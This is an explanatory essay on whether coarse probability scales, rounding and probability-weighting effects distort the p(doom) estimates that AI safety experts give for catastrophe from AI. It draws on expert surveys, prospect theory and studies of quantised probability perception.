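# Do coarse probability scales distort the risk estimates of AI safety experts?

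## What AI safety experts are asked to estimate

AI safety is research on how to keep advanced AI systems from doing serious harm. Journalists, survey teams and colleagues often ask people in the field for the probability of a catastrophe, such as AI killing everyone or permanently taking control of the future from humans. Insiders call the answer a "p(doom)", short for probability of doom. These numbers circulated mostly among researchers for years, then reached a mass audience in September 2026.

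Jacob Coxon, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, resigned that month with a public post accusing the leading laboratories of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, backed him and put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade above 10%. Axios reported in *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* that Coxon's post had drawn more than 110 million views. The article also gave estimates from Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate and neural network pioneer, of 10% to 20%, and from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, of a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly". Axios noted that a 10% p(doom) can be shorthand inside a laboratory for enormous uncertainty about something unprecedented, but that people outside heard it roughly as they would hear an aircraft maker's head of safety announce a one-in-ten chance of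 disaster before take-off.

Small differences in these numbers can matter a lot. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, the mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026) relays an argument for drawing mathematicians into AI safety: if they cut the probability of extinction by 0.1%, the expected number of lives saved exceeds eight million (a thousandth of the world's population). On that reasoning, a tenth of a percentage point justifies a career, but a person who answers in whole percentages cannot express a difference that small.

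### Who answers, and in what form

An *elicitation* is a structured procedure for getting a person to state a belief as a number. A *judged probability* is the probability a person states when asked how likely an event is, with or without an elicitation. Hubinger wrote his in a post, without an elicitation. Most survey figures come from a handful of formats.

The simplest question format is an empty box for a percentage. The research group AI Impacts, in its *FAQ* on survey method, describes putting such questions to thousands of researchers who had published machine-learning papers. Other surveys offer a list of ranges to tick, as the organisers of a Harvard event did for their audience in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts to spread 100 points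 over five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, asked for a best guess with bounds around it, though the respondents were 241 language models and not people.

The Forecasting Research Institute asks for several numbers at once. For its *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, a standing panel gave separate probabilities for 2030, 2050 and 2100, and for worlds with slow and with rapid AI progress. *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* describes the institute's 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which brought together domain experts and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-range forecasts. Staff polls are less formal. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that Anthropic based its judgement of one model's ability to automate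 research, and therefore of the risk, mainly on a survey of 16 employees.

Few of the people in the big surveys are AI safety experts in the strict sense. Only 10.3% of AI Impacts' respondents said they were particularly interested in the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 people, 9.3% of them safety researchers, and mostly asked how far they agreed with statements. Saeri and colleagues' panel is closer to a group of safety experts, since members needed a record of work or publication on AI governance and risk. Headlines about what "AI experts" believe therefore often report the views of machine-learning researchers, while the public hears from individual safety researchers through quotations like Hubinger's.

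### How far apart two probabilities are

The gap between 0.1% and 1% is 0.9 percentage points, while the gap between 1% and 10% is 9 points. The ratio is the same in both cases, because each probability is ten times the one before, a difference that scientists call an *order of magnitude*.

The *odds* of an event are the probability p that it happens divided by the probability that it does not, or p/(1−p). The *log-odds* are the logarithm of the odds.

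| Probability | One chance in | Odds | Log-odds (base 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 1 to 999 | −3.00 |
| 1% | 100 | 1 to 99 | −2.00 |
| 10% | 10 | 1 to 9 | −0.95 |

The two steps come out almost the same length, 1.00 and 1.04. This is the natural measure for evidence. If someone learns a fact that is ten times as likely in a world heading for catastrophe as in a safe one, their odds of catastrophe multiply by ten whatever they were before, so a belief of 0.1% becomes about 1%, and 1% becomes about 9%. For counting expected lives, as in Gowers's example, percentage points are the right measure. Neither measure suits every purpose, and much of the argument over whether a scale is too coarse depends on which one a person has in mind.

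Experts' answers do cover this range. The Forecasting Research Institute's median expert put the chance of an AI catastrophe killing more than a tenth of humanity at 0.08% by 2030 if progress is slow, and at 10% by 2100 if progress to 2030 is rapid. The second figure is 125 times the first. A form that accepted only whole percentages could not have recorded the lower one.

Information is measured in *bits*, and n bits can distinguish 2 to the power n categories. The whole percentages from 0 to 100 give 101 possible answers, so each answer can carry at most about 6.7 bits. A respondent who only ever says 0, 1, 5, 10, 20, 50, 80 or 90% is choosing among eight answers, which carry at most 3 bits each. But the number of bits doesn't show where the answers lie. No whole percentage falls between 0% and 1%, so most of the 6.7 bits are useless to someone whose beliefs all fall in that range.

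### From private belief to published figure

Five steps lie between what a researcher believes and what a newspaper prints.

The process begins with internal resolution, which is how finely a person distinguishes between probabilities. If 0.1% and 1% both feel like "very unlikely" to someone, that person is *lumping* them, or treating different probabilities as the same. A questionnaire cannot recover a distinction the person never made.

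When people estimate a probability, they choose round numbers such as 5%, 10% and 50% more often than nearby ones. These round numbers are called *focal answers*. Someone who believes the risk is about 7% may write 5% or 10% without thinking of it as a change. Public figures are often even less precise. *Stop trusting the extinction math* (Shendruk, 2026) lists the p(doom)s of five well-known people, and three of them are inequalities: above 95% for the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, above 80% for Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, and above 0%, which excludes only zero, for OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman.

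In a *1-in-X format*, respondents give the X in "one chance in X" instead of a percentage, which makes one in 100,000 about as easy to write as one in ten. When the questioner supplies the categories, answers can drift towards an even split across those categories, an effect called *partition dependence*.

Someone then pools the answers, and the result depends on which average they use. For the 1,321 AI researchers who answered one of AI Impacts' questions, Kauk gives a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%, more than three times as high. The middle 90% of answers ran from 0% to 70%.

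In the last step, people use the estimate to make decisions. A *decision weight* is the influence a probability has on a person's choices, and a *probability weighting function* is the curve that converts probabilities into decision weights. The well-known tendency to overweight small probabilities concerns how an official or voter acts on the estimate. Whether it also inflates the number an expert states is a separate question. Some users put the estimates into formal risk models. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, propose that regulators compare the output of such models with fixed tolerance thresholds, in which case the difference between 9% and 11% may determine whether a risk is considered tolerable.

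Requoting can also distort an estimate. Hubinger put the chance that AI could kill all humans at more than 10% within the next decade. CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* (2026) omits the deadline from its headline. Shendruk, in an article that warns readers against such figures, restates the claim as a one-in-ten chance and changes the date to 2030. Published numbers may then reappear as new estimates. The language models that Kauk questioned gave a median of 10%, and 18% of their explanations mentioned surveys, experts, forecasters or the like. Kauk thinks the figure probably repeats what people had already written.

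### Three things a coarse scale can do

A *coarse scale* is a set of permitted or habitual answers spaced too widely to express differences that matter. It has three kinds of effects, which don't necessarily occur together.

A coarse scale can lose information without introducing bias. A researcher whose estimate falls from 5.4% to 4.6% after a reassuring result writes 5% both times, so the change isn't recorded. Across many people, though, rounding up and rounding down can cancel out and leave the average unchanged.

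A coarse scale can also push answers in one direction. Suppose ten researchers each believe 0.1%, have to answer in whole percentages, and refuse to write 0% because they do not think the thing impossible. All ten write 1%. The group's figure is now ten times too high, and recruiting a thousand more people like them would not help. (If they all give in and write 0%, the error runs the other way, and in log-odds it is infinite.)

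A coarse scale can also hide disagreement. If the lowest option is "0–5%", a researcher who puts the risk at 0.01% and another who puts it at 4% tick the same box, even though their estimates differ by a factor of 400.

### Errors that are not about scales

Risk estimates can go wrong even on a fine-grained scale, most obviously because people are answering different questions. Scribner (2026), in *Here's how AI could kill us all*, points out that some people use "doom" to mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or a loss of control over society. Deadlines and conditions also vary, for example among the statements by laboratory researchers collected in a footnote to *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026).

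| Who | What has to happen | By when, and on what condition | Figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hubinger, in Axios | AI kills all humans | within a decade | over 10% |
| Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* | human extinction | no date given | about 50% |
| Marcus Williams of OpenAI, in the same footnote | human extinction | within three years, without regulation or a coordinated slowdown | 70% |
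| Machine-learning authors, AI Impacts | extinction or similarly severe, permanent disempowerment | no date | median 5% |
| Expert panel, Forecasting Research Institute | AI causes the deaths of over 10% of people within five years | by 2100, if progress to 2030 is rapid | median 10% |
| Risk specialists, Saeri and colleagues | over a million deaths, over $100 billion in losses, or comparable harm, from "dangerous capabilities" | within five years, on business as usual | mean 21.5% |

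Most of that spread could arise even if everyone in this table agreed on the facts. The death threshold in the last row is roughly 800 times lower than in the row above it.

The estimates also depend on who replies. AI Impacts heard back from 15% of the researchers it contacted in 2023 and Field from 10%. Saeri and colleagues warn that experts who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may worry more than those who do not. But AI Impacts found the same 5% median among respondents who had given the subject little or no thought, so committed campaigners probably do not explain that figure.

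Motives are harder to determine. *The problem with P(doom)* (Harford, 2026) lists reasons for making a forecast that have little to do with accuracy, including small talk, attention and reputation. Many readers took Hubinger's post for fear marketing ahead of Anthropic's stock market flotation, but The Information's *Why An Anthropic Researcher's Terminator-Style Warning Caught Fire* reported that the warning might complicate the flotation. An outsider can think of a motive for overstating the risk and another for keeping quiet about it, but cannot tell from the estimate which applied.

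Surveys rarely separate these errors from the effects of the scale, because two surveys usually differ in more than one respect. At the Harvard event, the median answer before the talks fell in the 40–60% range, while AI Impacts had earlier got a median of 5% from researchers with a very similar question. The Harvard survey offered ranges instead of an empty box, but that may not explain the gap. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* lists other differences: a self-selected audience, a different population, an added word in the question ("unimpeded"), and an interval of more than two years in which AI advanced considerably. To isolate the effect of the scale, a study would have to randomly assign formats to people from the same group and keep everything else fixed.

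### No outcome to score against

Ordinary forecasts can be checked by waiting to see who was right. Harford describes how the psychologist Philip Tetlock held experts accountable by tying their forecasts to an objective measure and setting a deadline. Harford calls this approach "not wholly satisfactory" for forecasts of the death of all humans. No AI catastrophe of the kind these surveys ask about has occurred, so there is no record of hits and misses and no base rate to start from.

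If the deadline passed without a catastrophe, that would do little to show whether 0.1% or 1% was the better estimate. Forecasts can be graded with a *proper scoring rule*, which gives forecasters their best expected score when they state their true belief. One such rule, the logarithmic rule, takes the natural logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome. If no catastrophe happened, someone who said 0.1% would score −0.001 and someone who said 1% would score −0.010, which is nearly the same. Only a catastrophe would produce a large difference (−6.9 against −4.6), and it might leave nobody to score the forecasts.

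Forecasts of smaller harms offer a partial check on experts' judgment because they can be compared with what happens. The Forecasting Research Institute also asked for the chance of an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by 2050, and the median expert answered 62%. Harford thinks such losses might well reveal something about the larger risks. They might, but a person can be very good at judging events with a probability near 62% and still be unable to tell a 0.08% chance from a 0.8% chance.

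Shendruk calls a p(doom) "a hunch with a percent sign", and Scribner reports that Hinton, who supplies one of the most quoted, told CNN that anybody giving such numbers is "really just making a wild guess". AI Impacts grants that the forecasts are unreliable but argues that policy rests on guesses about the future anyway, so the guesses of informed people are worth making public. This dispute is about whether the numbers match the world. A separate question is whether they match what the experts believe. If an expert's hunch of 0.1% is published as 1%, the published figure misstates the expert's belief, even if the hunch was worthless. Researchers can study this second kind of error without waiting for a catastrophe, by putting the same question to comparable people in different formats or by testing how people handle probabilities where the right answer is known.

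## Probability weighting and stated estimates

People tend to overweight small probabilities when they choose between gambles. Those choices reveal decision weights, whereas AI Impacts' median of 5% is a judged probability. The researchers' real belief may still be closer to 1%, but whether the finding supports that depends on how psychologists obtained the weights.

### Inferring a weight from a choice

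Nobody can observe a decision weight directly, so researchers infer it from the prices people put on gambles. Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*, tested 25 graduate students with no special training in decision theory, each in three one-hour computer sessions. The screen showed a gamble, such as a 25% chance of winning $150 and a 75% chance of winning $50, along with seven sure amounts. The student chose between the gamble and each sure amount. A second, more closely spaced set of amounts then narrowed down the point at which the student switched. The researchers took that point as the gamble's *certainty equivalent*, the sure amount the person values as much as the gamble. The students never estimated a probability, because the screen supplied them all.

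The median student valued an even chance of winning $100 at $36. In prospect theory, Tversky and Kahneman's account of how people choose, a gamble that pays x with probability p is worth w(p) × v(x), where v(x) is the subjective value of the money and w is the probability weighting function. They estimated v(x) as x^0.88, so each extra dollar adds slightly less value than the one before. Setting the value of $36 equal to the value of the gamble gives 36^0.88 = w(0.5) × 100^0.88, so w(0.5) is about 0.41, which means the student gave a 50% chance a weight of about 41%.

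Tversky and Kahneman put 56 gambles through this procedure, half of them over losses, and fitted a curve with a single parameter, g:

w(p) = p^g / (p^g + (1−p)^g)^(1/g)

When g is 1, the weight equals the probability. The further g falls below 1, the more the curve bends. The median student had a g of 0.61 for gains and 0.69 for losses. For a 1% chance of a gain, the weight is 0.01^0.61 / (0.01^0.61 + 0.99^0.61)^(1/0.61) = 0.060 / 1.090, or about 5.5%. By the same formula, a 5% chance of a gain has a weight of about 13%, and a 90% chance has a weight of about 71%.

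Tversky and Kahneman claimed that their weighting curve fit reasonably well only for probabilities between 5% and 95%. They wrote that nearer the ends, people may greatly overweight a very small probability or neglect it altogether. Their data at 1% are erratic. The median student found a 1% chance of losing $200 as bad as losing $3 for certain, and a 1% chance of losing $400 as bad as losing $14. Doubling the possible loss should roughly double the equivalent certain loss, but here the certain loss more than quadrupled. Many estimates of the probability of AI catastrophe are at or below 5%, where the curve is least reliable.

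### Other curves

Prelec (1998), in *The Probability Weighting Function*, derived a different family of curves from axioms about choice. The version with two parameters is

w(p) = exp(−d(−ln p)^g)

Here g controls the bend, as before, and d controls the height: raising d lowers every weight. When d is 1, the curve crosses the diagonal (the line on which weight equals probability) at 1/e, or about 37%, whatever the value of g. That is close to the crossing point of about one third that Prelec reports from earlier measurements. In Tversky and Kahneman's formula, by contrast, changing g moves the crossing point as well as the bend. (A stepped version of Prelec's curve also exists, for people who lump neighbouring probabilities.)

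A third form is a straight line in log-odds. Richard Gonzalez and George Wu used it for gambles in 1999, and Hang Zhang and Laurence Maloney later applied it much more widely:

log-odds of w(p) = g × log-odds of p + (1−g) × log-odds of p₀

The slope g is the share of each difference in log-odds that remains after weighting. With a g of 0.6, a tenfold difference in odds becomes about fourfold. The parameter p₀ is the probability at which the line crosses the diagonal. In *The bounded rationality of probability distortion*, Zhang, Ren and Maloney (2020) report that this line fitted 20 datasets from 12 studies of probability, relative frequency and confidence, but they caution that no theory motivates it.

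The parameters in the last two columns below are illustrative.

| Probability | Tversky and Kahneman, gains (g = 0.61) | Tversky and Kahneman, losses (g = 0.69) | Prelec (g = 0.65, d = 1) | Log-odds line (g = 0.6, p₀ = 37%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.4% | 0.8% | 3.0% | 1.3% |
| 1% | 5.5% | 4.0% | 6.7% | 4.9% |
| 5% | 13.2% | 11.1% | 13.0% | 12.1% |
| 10% | 18.6% | 17.0% | 17.9% | 17.7% |
| 50% | 42.1% | 45.4% | 45.5% | 44.6% |
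| 90% | 71.2% | 77.5% | 79.3% | 75.1% |

The choice of probability weighting formula makes little difference at probabilities of 5% and above. At 0.1%, the formulas give weights that differ by a factor of more than three, and Tversky and Kahneman's data don't include probabilities that low.

All four curves widen the gap between 0.1% and 1% in percentage points but narrow it as a ratio. On the gains curve, the gap grows from 0.9 to 4.1 percentage points, while the ratio falls from ten to less than four. This is why psychologists can report, as *The role of ANS acuity and numeracy for the calibration* does, that people often tell proportions near 0 and 1 apart better than those in the middle, while a risk analyst who thinks in orders of magnitude complains that people tell them apart less well.

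### Judgment first, weighting second

A participant in these experiments reads the probability off a screen. An AI researcher has to come up with one. Fox and Tversky (1998), in *A Belief-Based Account of Decision Under Uncertainty*, proposed that people who bet on real events go through two stages. They first judge the probability of the event A, written P(A). They then weight that judgment just as they would weight a known probability. A bet that pays x if A happens is therefore worth

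V = v(x) × w[P(A)]

Fox and Tversky tested the two-stage model by asking people to price bets on a poker chip drawn from an urn, where the odds were known, and bets on which team, division or conference would win the 1995 professional basketball championship. The same people also stated the probability of each basketball result. If the model is right, a person who gives a team a 20% chance should pay the same for a bet on that team as for an urn bet with a 20% chance of winning. A second study used a simulated economy, so that everyone had the same information and the researchers could compare judgments with the actual probabilities.

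The results of both studies fitted the two-stage model but violated the classical theory of choice, under which a risk-averse person should not value separate bets on every team in a division at more, in total, than a single bet on the division. People valued the separate bets at more when there were more than two possibilities. Their judged probabilities for the parts also added up to more than their judged probability for the whole, an error related to partition dependence. Fox and Tversky identify this error as a major cause of the inconsistent prices. *Nonlinear Decision Weights in Choice Under Uncertainty* also found support for the two-stage model, and separated the distortion that comes from judging an event's probability from the distortion that comes from weighting that judgment.

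An analyst would have no justification for running the 5% from AI Impacts' survey backwards through Tversky and Kahneman's curve to recover what the researchers "really" believe. In the two-stage model, the 5% is P(A), the output of the first stage. The curve applies in the second stage, which never took place because the respondents were stating an estimate and had no gamble to choose. Running the 5% backwards would therefore correct for a distortion that never occurred, and the change would be large. The gains curve turns 5% into 0.8%, and the losses curve, which seems the better choice for a catastrophe, turns it into 1.4%.

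It is also unclear which curve the analyst should invert, because the same person can have several. Zhang and colleagues describe an experiment by Wu and others in which people did an ordinary gambling task and a mathematically equivalent one that depended on their movements. People gave small probabilities too much weight in the gambles but tended to give them too little in the movement task.

Inverting a weighting curve does make sense when someone infers a belief from a bet. Suppose a researcher won't state a probability but would sell, for no less than $14, a ticket that pays $100 if AI causes some specified damage by 2030. That price doesn't imply a 14% belief, because it reflects the researcher's probability weighting and valuation of money as well as their judgment. Someone who knew the researcher's own w and v could correct for both. Average curves are a poor substitute. The median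 student in Tversky and Kahneman's experiment valued a 5% chance of $100 at $14, but inverting the curves with the experiment's median parameters turns that $14 into a probability of about 9%.

An interviewer can find P(A) without knowing the curve by offering the researcher a choice between the ticket and a draw from an urn that pays the same $100 with probability q, and adjusting q until the two seem equally good. Then v(x) × w[P(A)] = v(x) × w(q), the weighting and the money cancel out, and P(A) = q.

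Even this method assumes that people treat a bet on their own field like a bet on a draw from an urn. In *Preference and Belief*, Heath and Tversky (1991) found that people who consider themselves knowledgeable prefer to bet on their own judgment over an equally likely chance event, and will pay a significant premium to do so. An expert's q may therefore be higher than the probability the expert believes. The method also fails for extinction itself, because no one would be alive to receive the payout.

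### Judgments also drift towards the middle

Stated estimates can also be distorted. People tend to overestimate low probabilities and underestimate high ones even when no gamble is involved. In *Automatic and Fast Encoding of Representational Uncertainty Underlies the Distortion*, most of 22 people who reported relative frequencies from a changing display did this, although a few did the reverse. Participants in *Dissecting Bayes* saw a sample of points and estimated how much probability a marked interval covered. They systematically overestimated it for small and medium intervals.

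*Cognitive Uncertainty* (Enke and Graeber, 2023) provides the broadest evidence, from online experiments with more than 3,000 people. Some participants priced gambles, some forecast economic quantities such as inflation and stock returns, and others worked on puzzles with a known right answer. In a typical puzzle, a computer secretly picks one of two bags, bag R with a probability of, say, 10%, and then gives a clue that is right 70% of the time. If the clue points to R, then by Bayes's rule the probability that the computer picked R is 0.1 × 0.7 / (0.1 × 0.7 + 0.9 × 0.3), or about 21%.

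After each answer, Enke and Graeber asked how sure the person was of it. In the puzzles, participants gave the percentage chance that the correct probability lay within a window of two percentage points around their answer. They expressed some doubt about more than 90% of their puzzle answers. The less sure people were, the closer their answers were to 50:50, and this compression grew at each step from the surest quarter of participants to the least sure. Making the problems harder, for instance by displaying the probabilities as algebraic expressions, increased both the doubt and the compression. In the gambles, the median choice of people who reported no doubt showed essentially no probability weighting.

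Enke and Graeber explain the pattern with a model in which people have only a noisy idea of the right answer and hedge by averaging it with an intermediate default. If the default is 50% and carries a tenth of the weight, someone whose own estimate is 0.1% will say 5.1%, someone at 1% will say 5.9%, and someone at 95% will say 90.5%. So even a small weight on the default could produce AI Impacts' median of 5% from beliefs close to zero. It would also mean that the most alarmed researchers gave lower estimates than they believed.

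But a pull toward 50% can't fully explain every expert's estimate. Anyone who gave a 50% default a tenth of the weight would answer at least 5%, and the Forecasting Research Institute's median expert put one kind of AI catastrophe by 2030 at 0.08%. Experts with estimates that low must have used a much lower default or given the default very little weight. AI Impacts' respondents answered a different question and may have given a default more weight. Enke and Graeber's follow-up question is quick and free to ask, so a survey of AI experts could include it to test whether those who are less sure of their answers give estimates closer to 50%.

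Zhang and colleagues' results are evidence against correcting an expert's stated estimates by inverting a curve measured with gambles. That correction would rely on a single mechanism distorting both choices and judgments. In their study, 75 people priced gambles and also estimated the proportion of one colour in arrays of black and white dots, with the same 11 probabilities in both tasks. Most people's answers showed the familiar pattern in both tasks, though about 10% showed the opposite one, and the distortions in the dot judgments were small. People whose gambles followed a steeply bent curve were no more likely to compress their dot judgments, and the crossing points in the two tasks were only weakly correlated (0.23). Estimating dots is very different from forecasting a catastrophe, but if a person's gambling curve doesn't predict their dot judgments, there is little reason to expect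 it to correct their p(doom).

A measure of the capacity of each person's internal probability scale did correlate across the two tasks, at 0.40. Zhang and colleagues' *bounded log-odds* model assumes that people represent probabilities as log-odds on an internal scale of fixed length, with random noise. If the scale covers a wide range of probabilities, neighbouring values sit so close together that the noise confuses them. A narrower range separates them better but cuts off everything outside it. In the model, people then shift their answers towards an anchor, and shift them further where the noise is greater.

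The ranges that best fitted the data were about 16% to 80% for the dots and 35% to 85% for the gambles, although the probabilities in the tasks ran from 1% to 99%. The researchers calculated that these ranges carry within 3% of the most information such a scale can carry, whereas trying to cover the full range would have fallen 12% to 17% short. *The Bayesian Origin of the Probability Weighting Function in Human Representation* (2025) calls the bounded log-odds model the most quantitatively successful account so far and uses it as the main benchmark for a Bayesian rival. Both studies concern quick, repeated responses to numbers and displays, whereas an expert who spends an hour on a forecast can write down 0.08% whatever the limits of intuition.

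### Random error near zero

Carelessness can also make low estimates too high on average, even when experts don't lean towards a default, because an error near zero has more room to go up than down. Suppose an expert believes the risk is 1% and is as likely to overstate the odds tenfold as to understate them tenfold. The two possible answers are about 9.2% and 0.1%. Their average is about 4.6%, more than four times what the expert believes, even though the errors are symmetric in log-odds.

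Suppose everyone in a survey believes the risk is 1%, but one respondent in ten picks a random number between 0% and 100% without reading the question. The mean rises to about 5.9%, while the median barely moves because there are too few careless answers to shift it. Such noise might explain some of the gap between AI Impacts' mean of 16.2% and its median of 5%, but it doesn't explain the median itself well.

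Ido Erev, Thomas Wallsten and David Budescu pointed out in 1994 that random error can make the same judgments look too moderate or too extreme, depending on whether one groups them by true chance or by stated estimate. Suppose a forecaster faces 100 events with a true chance of 1% and 100 with a true chance of 20%, and mixes up the two kinds one time in ten. Her average estimate for the 1% events is 2.9%, so she seems to exaggerate small risks. But of the 100 events she labels 1%, ten are really 20% events, so their average true chance is also 2.9%, and she seems to understate small risks.

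Someone reading a survey has the stated estimate and wants to infer the true probability. In this example they should revise a low estimate upwards, whereas inverting the weighting curve would lower it. How far to revise depends on how noisy the forecaster's estimates are and on the mix of events being forecast, which nobody knows for AI catastrophe.

Bedi (2025), in *Probability Distortions Reflect Boundary Repulsions*, argues that the ends of the scale cause much of the distortion. If people know that a probability must lie between 0% and 100% but have only a noisy sense of where, their best guess will be further from the edge than the true value is. If so, answers should also vary less near an edge, which Bedi confirmed in preregistered experiments on lottery pricing and visual estimation. In one test, adding a boundary at 50% produced two weighting curves side by side and shifted what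 people would pay for lotteries by about 15%. Bedi argues that earlier noise models, including those of Enke and Graeber and of Zhang and colleagues, can't explain the drop in variability near the edges.

### Trained people, and the people who read the estimates

AI researchers are more comfortable with numbers than most people, which may protect them somewhat, since more numerate people tend to show flatter weighting curves in gambling experiments. Professional experience with risk seems to help less. Tversky and Kahneman gave 156 money managers two choices that depended on how far the Dow Jones index moved by the next day's close. In the first, one option paid $25,000 whatever happened. The other paid $25,000 if the change was below 30 points, nothing if it was between 30 and 35, and $75,000 if it was above 35. The sure $25,000 was chosen by 68% of the managers. The second choice was the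 same except that neither option paid anything for a change below 30. Since this took the same amount away from both options, it should not have changed anyone's preference, but 77% now chose the option that could pay $75,000. This incompatible pair of choices was made by 53% of the managers, compared with 46% of 98 Stanford students given a similar problem about a football game.

The managers' result is about choices, so it is weak evidence about the numbers a trained person would state. Enke and Graeber's work suggests that distortion in stated numbers depends mainly on how sure people feel of their answer. A machine-learning researcher may be quite sure what 1% means but have very little idea whether 1% is right. These experiments tested students, money managers and members of the public, and their most relevant finding for AI safety researchers is the general observation that numeracy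 reduces distortion.

Probability weighting can distort decisions based on a published estimate even if the expert judged the probability perfectly. A minister may read that experts put a risk at 5% and have to decide whether to spend money or political capital on it. If the minister weights losses like the median student in Tversky and Kahneman's study, they will treat the 5% as if it were 11%, and a rise from 5% to 10% as if it were a rise from 11% to 17%. Formal rules can limit this effect. If a regulator compares an estimate with a fixed tolerance threshold, as Touzet and colleagues propose, weighting does not affect the comparison, although it may have affected whoever set the threshold.

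Probability weighting can also affect experts' own choices. A researcher who resigns over a 10% risk may be weighting it as if it were 17%. That would affect the decision to resign but would not make the stated 10% less sincere. It would be wrong to lower a published estimate to offset its readers' probability weighting. A minister given a figure of 1.4% instead of 5% might well act as if the risk were 5%, but would have been misinformed about what the experts think.

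## How finely people tell probabilities apart

The weighting curves described so far are smooth, so any change in a probability changes its weight. A smooth curve can shrink the difference between 3% and 5% but never removes it, whereas lumping the two together gives them the same weight.

Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky included lumping in their original 1979 version of prospect theory. They thought that people simplify a gamble before they evaluate it. Someone offered a 49% chance of winning 101 will probably treat it as an even chance of winning 100, and people often drop very unlikely outcomes. As a result, Kahneman and Tversky argued, people either ignore highly unlikely events or give them too much weight. They also suggested that there may be a smallest nonzero weight a person can give an event, which would leave a gap at the bottom of the curve.

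Choices in one of their problems are consistent with lumping but can't show that it happened. When 66 people chose between a 45% chance of 6,000 Israeli pounds and a 90% chance of 3,000, 86% took the likelier prize. When the chances were 0.1% and 0.2%, 73% took the bigger prize, although it was still half as likely as the other. Perhaps they treated 0.1% and 0.2% as the same and looked only at the money. But people would also switch if they told the two probabilities apart and weighted them along a smooth curve that compresses ratios near zero.

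Insurance experiments support the claim that people either ignore small risks or exaggerate them. In *Insurance for Low-Probability Hazards*, McClelland, Schulze and Coursey (1993) had people bid real money to insure against a $4 loss, at probabilities from 1% to 90%. Average bids stayed close to the expected loss except at 1%, where some people bid nothing and others bid far more than the expected loss of four cents. The split remained when the researchers raised the loss to $40. *Protecting Against Low-Probability Disasters* describes a similar division with large stakes and very small probabilities. When the probabilities were ambiguous, more people were willing to pay something, and they paid more. Few people in a group divided this way are close to its average. Probabilities of AI catastrophe are ambiguous too, but insurance bids, like prices for gambles, are not stated beliefs about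 probability.

### A curve with sixteen steps

In 2020 the engineers James Tee and Desmond Taylor reported a more direct test. They used the idea of *quantisation* from digital recording, where a computer rounds each measurement of a sound wave to the nearest of a fixed number of levels. They started with Prelec's curve, in which g sets the bend and d sets the height, and divided its vertical axis, the decision weight from 0 to 1, into 2^n equal steps. All probabilities whose weights on the smooth curve fall within the same step get the same weight. A 4-bit curve (n = 4) has 16 steps, each 0.0625 high. Someone with a scale like this might treat 57% and 58.5% as the same chance.

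Tee and Taylor ran three gambling experiments with 87 participants, who saw the chances as coloured areas on roulette wheels. For each person, they fitted the smooth curve and stepped curves of various precisions, then compared how well each one accounted for that person's choices. A 4-bit curve fitted best for 59 of the 76 people they analysed (78%).

They also tested the method on simulated gamblers whose precision they knew. It could not tell precisions of 6 bits and above apart. A 6-bit curve has 64 steps, each less than 0.016 high, and steps that small had too little effect on the simulated choices to be detected. The method can therefore identify a scale as coarse as 4 bits, but it can't distinguish a scale with 64 steps from one with a thousand.

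Tee and Taylor illustrated the model with a curve where d = 0.9 and g = 0.6. The edges of its steps are the probabilities at which the smooth weight reaches 1/16, 2/16 and so on. For the lowest edge, exp(−0.9(−ln p)^0.6) = 1/16, so −ln p = (2.773/0.9)^(1/0.6) = 6.52, and p is about 0.15%. The six lowest steps are as follows.

| Smooth decision weight | Probabilities that share the step | Width in percentage points | Highest divided by lowest |
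|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.0625 | below 0.15% | 0.15 | no limit |
| 0.0625 to 0.125 | 0.15% to 1.8% | 1.6 | 12 |
| 0.125 to 0.1875 | 1.8% to 6.0% | 4.2 | 3.4 |
| 0.1875 to 0.25 | 6.0% to 12.8% | 6.8 | 2.1 |
| 0.25 to 0.3125 | 12.8% to 21.6% | 8.8 | 1.7 |
| 0.3125 to 0.375 | 21.6% to 31.5% | 10 | 1.5 |

A person with this scale would give 3% and 5% the same weight, and would also weight one in a thousand and one in a million equally. They would treat risks of 9% and 11% as equal too, even if a regulator's tolerance threshold lay between them. Yet they would give 5.9% and 6.1% different weights, because the edge of a step lies between them. As with the smooth curves, differences near zero are stretched in percentage points and compressed as ratios, so the lowest steps are the narrowest in percentage points and the widest as ratios.

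Nobody fitted this curve to data from AI experts. The point where the bottom step ends depends heavily on the assumptions. With 5 bits instead of 4, it ends at about one in 13,000, so one in a thousand and one in a million fall on different steps. With 6 bits, it ends at about one in 370,000. With 4 bits but a curve with d = 1 and g = 0.65, it ends at about one in 125.

A stepped curve also needs a rule for the weight of each step. If the bottom step gets a weight of zero, the person ignores a risk of one in a thousand. If it gets the weight at its midpoint, about 3.1%, the person treats a risk of one in a million as about 31,000 times larger than it is. The same coarse scale could therefore produce either the neglect or the exaggeration of small probabilities that Kahneman and Tversky observed.

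### Steps or noise

Tee and Taylor's result is limited evidence about small risks because the experiments showed probabilities on wheels. A 5% chance takes up 18 degrees of a wheel and a 3% chance about 11 degrees, a difference most people can see if they look carefully. But on a wheel 20 centimetres across, a 0.1% chance is about 0.6 millimetres wide at the rim, and a chance of one in a million is less than a thousandth of a millimetre wide. The experiments included few probabilities near zero, so the positions of the lowest edges come mainly from the formula. Since participants judged coloured areas by eye, some of the coarseness may also come from the limits of vision.

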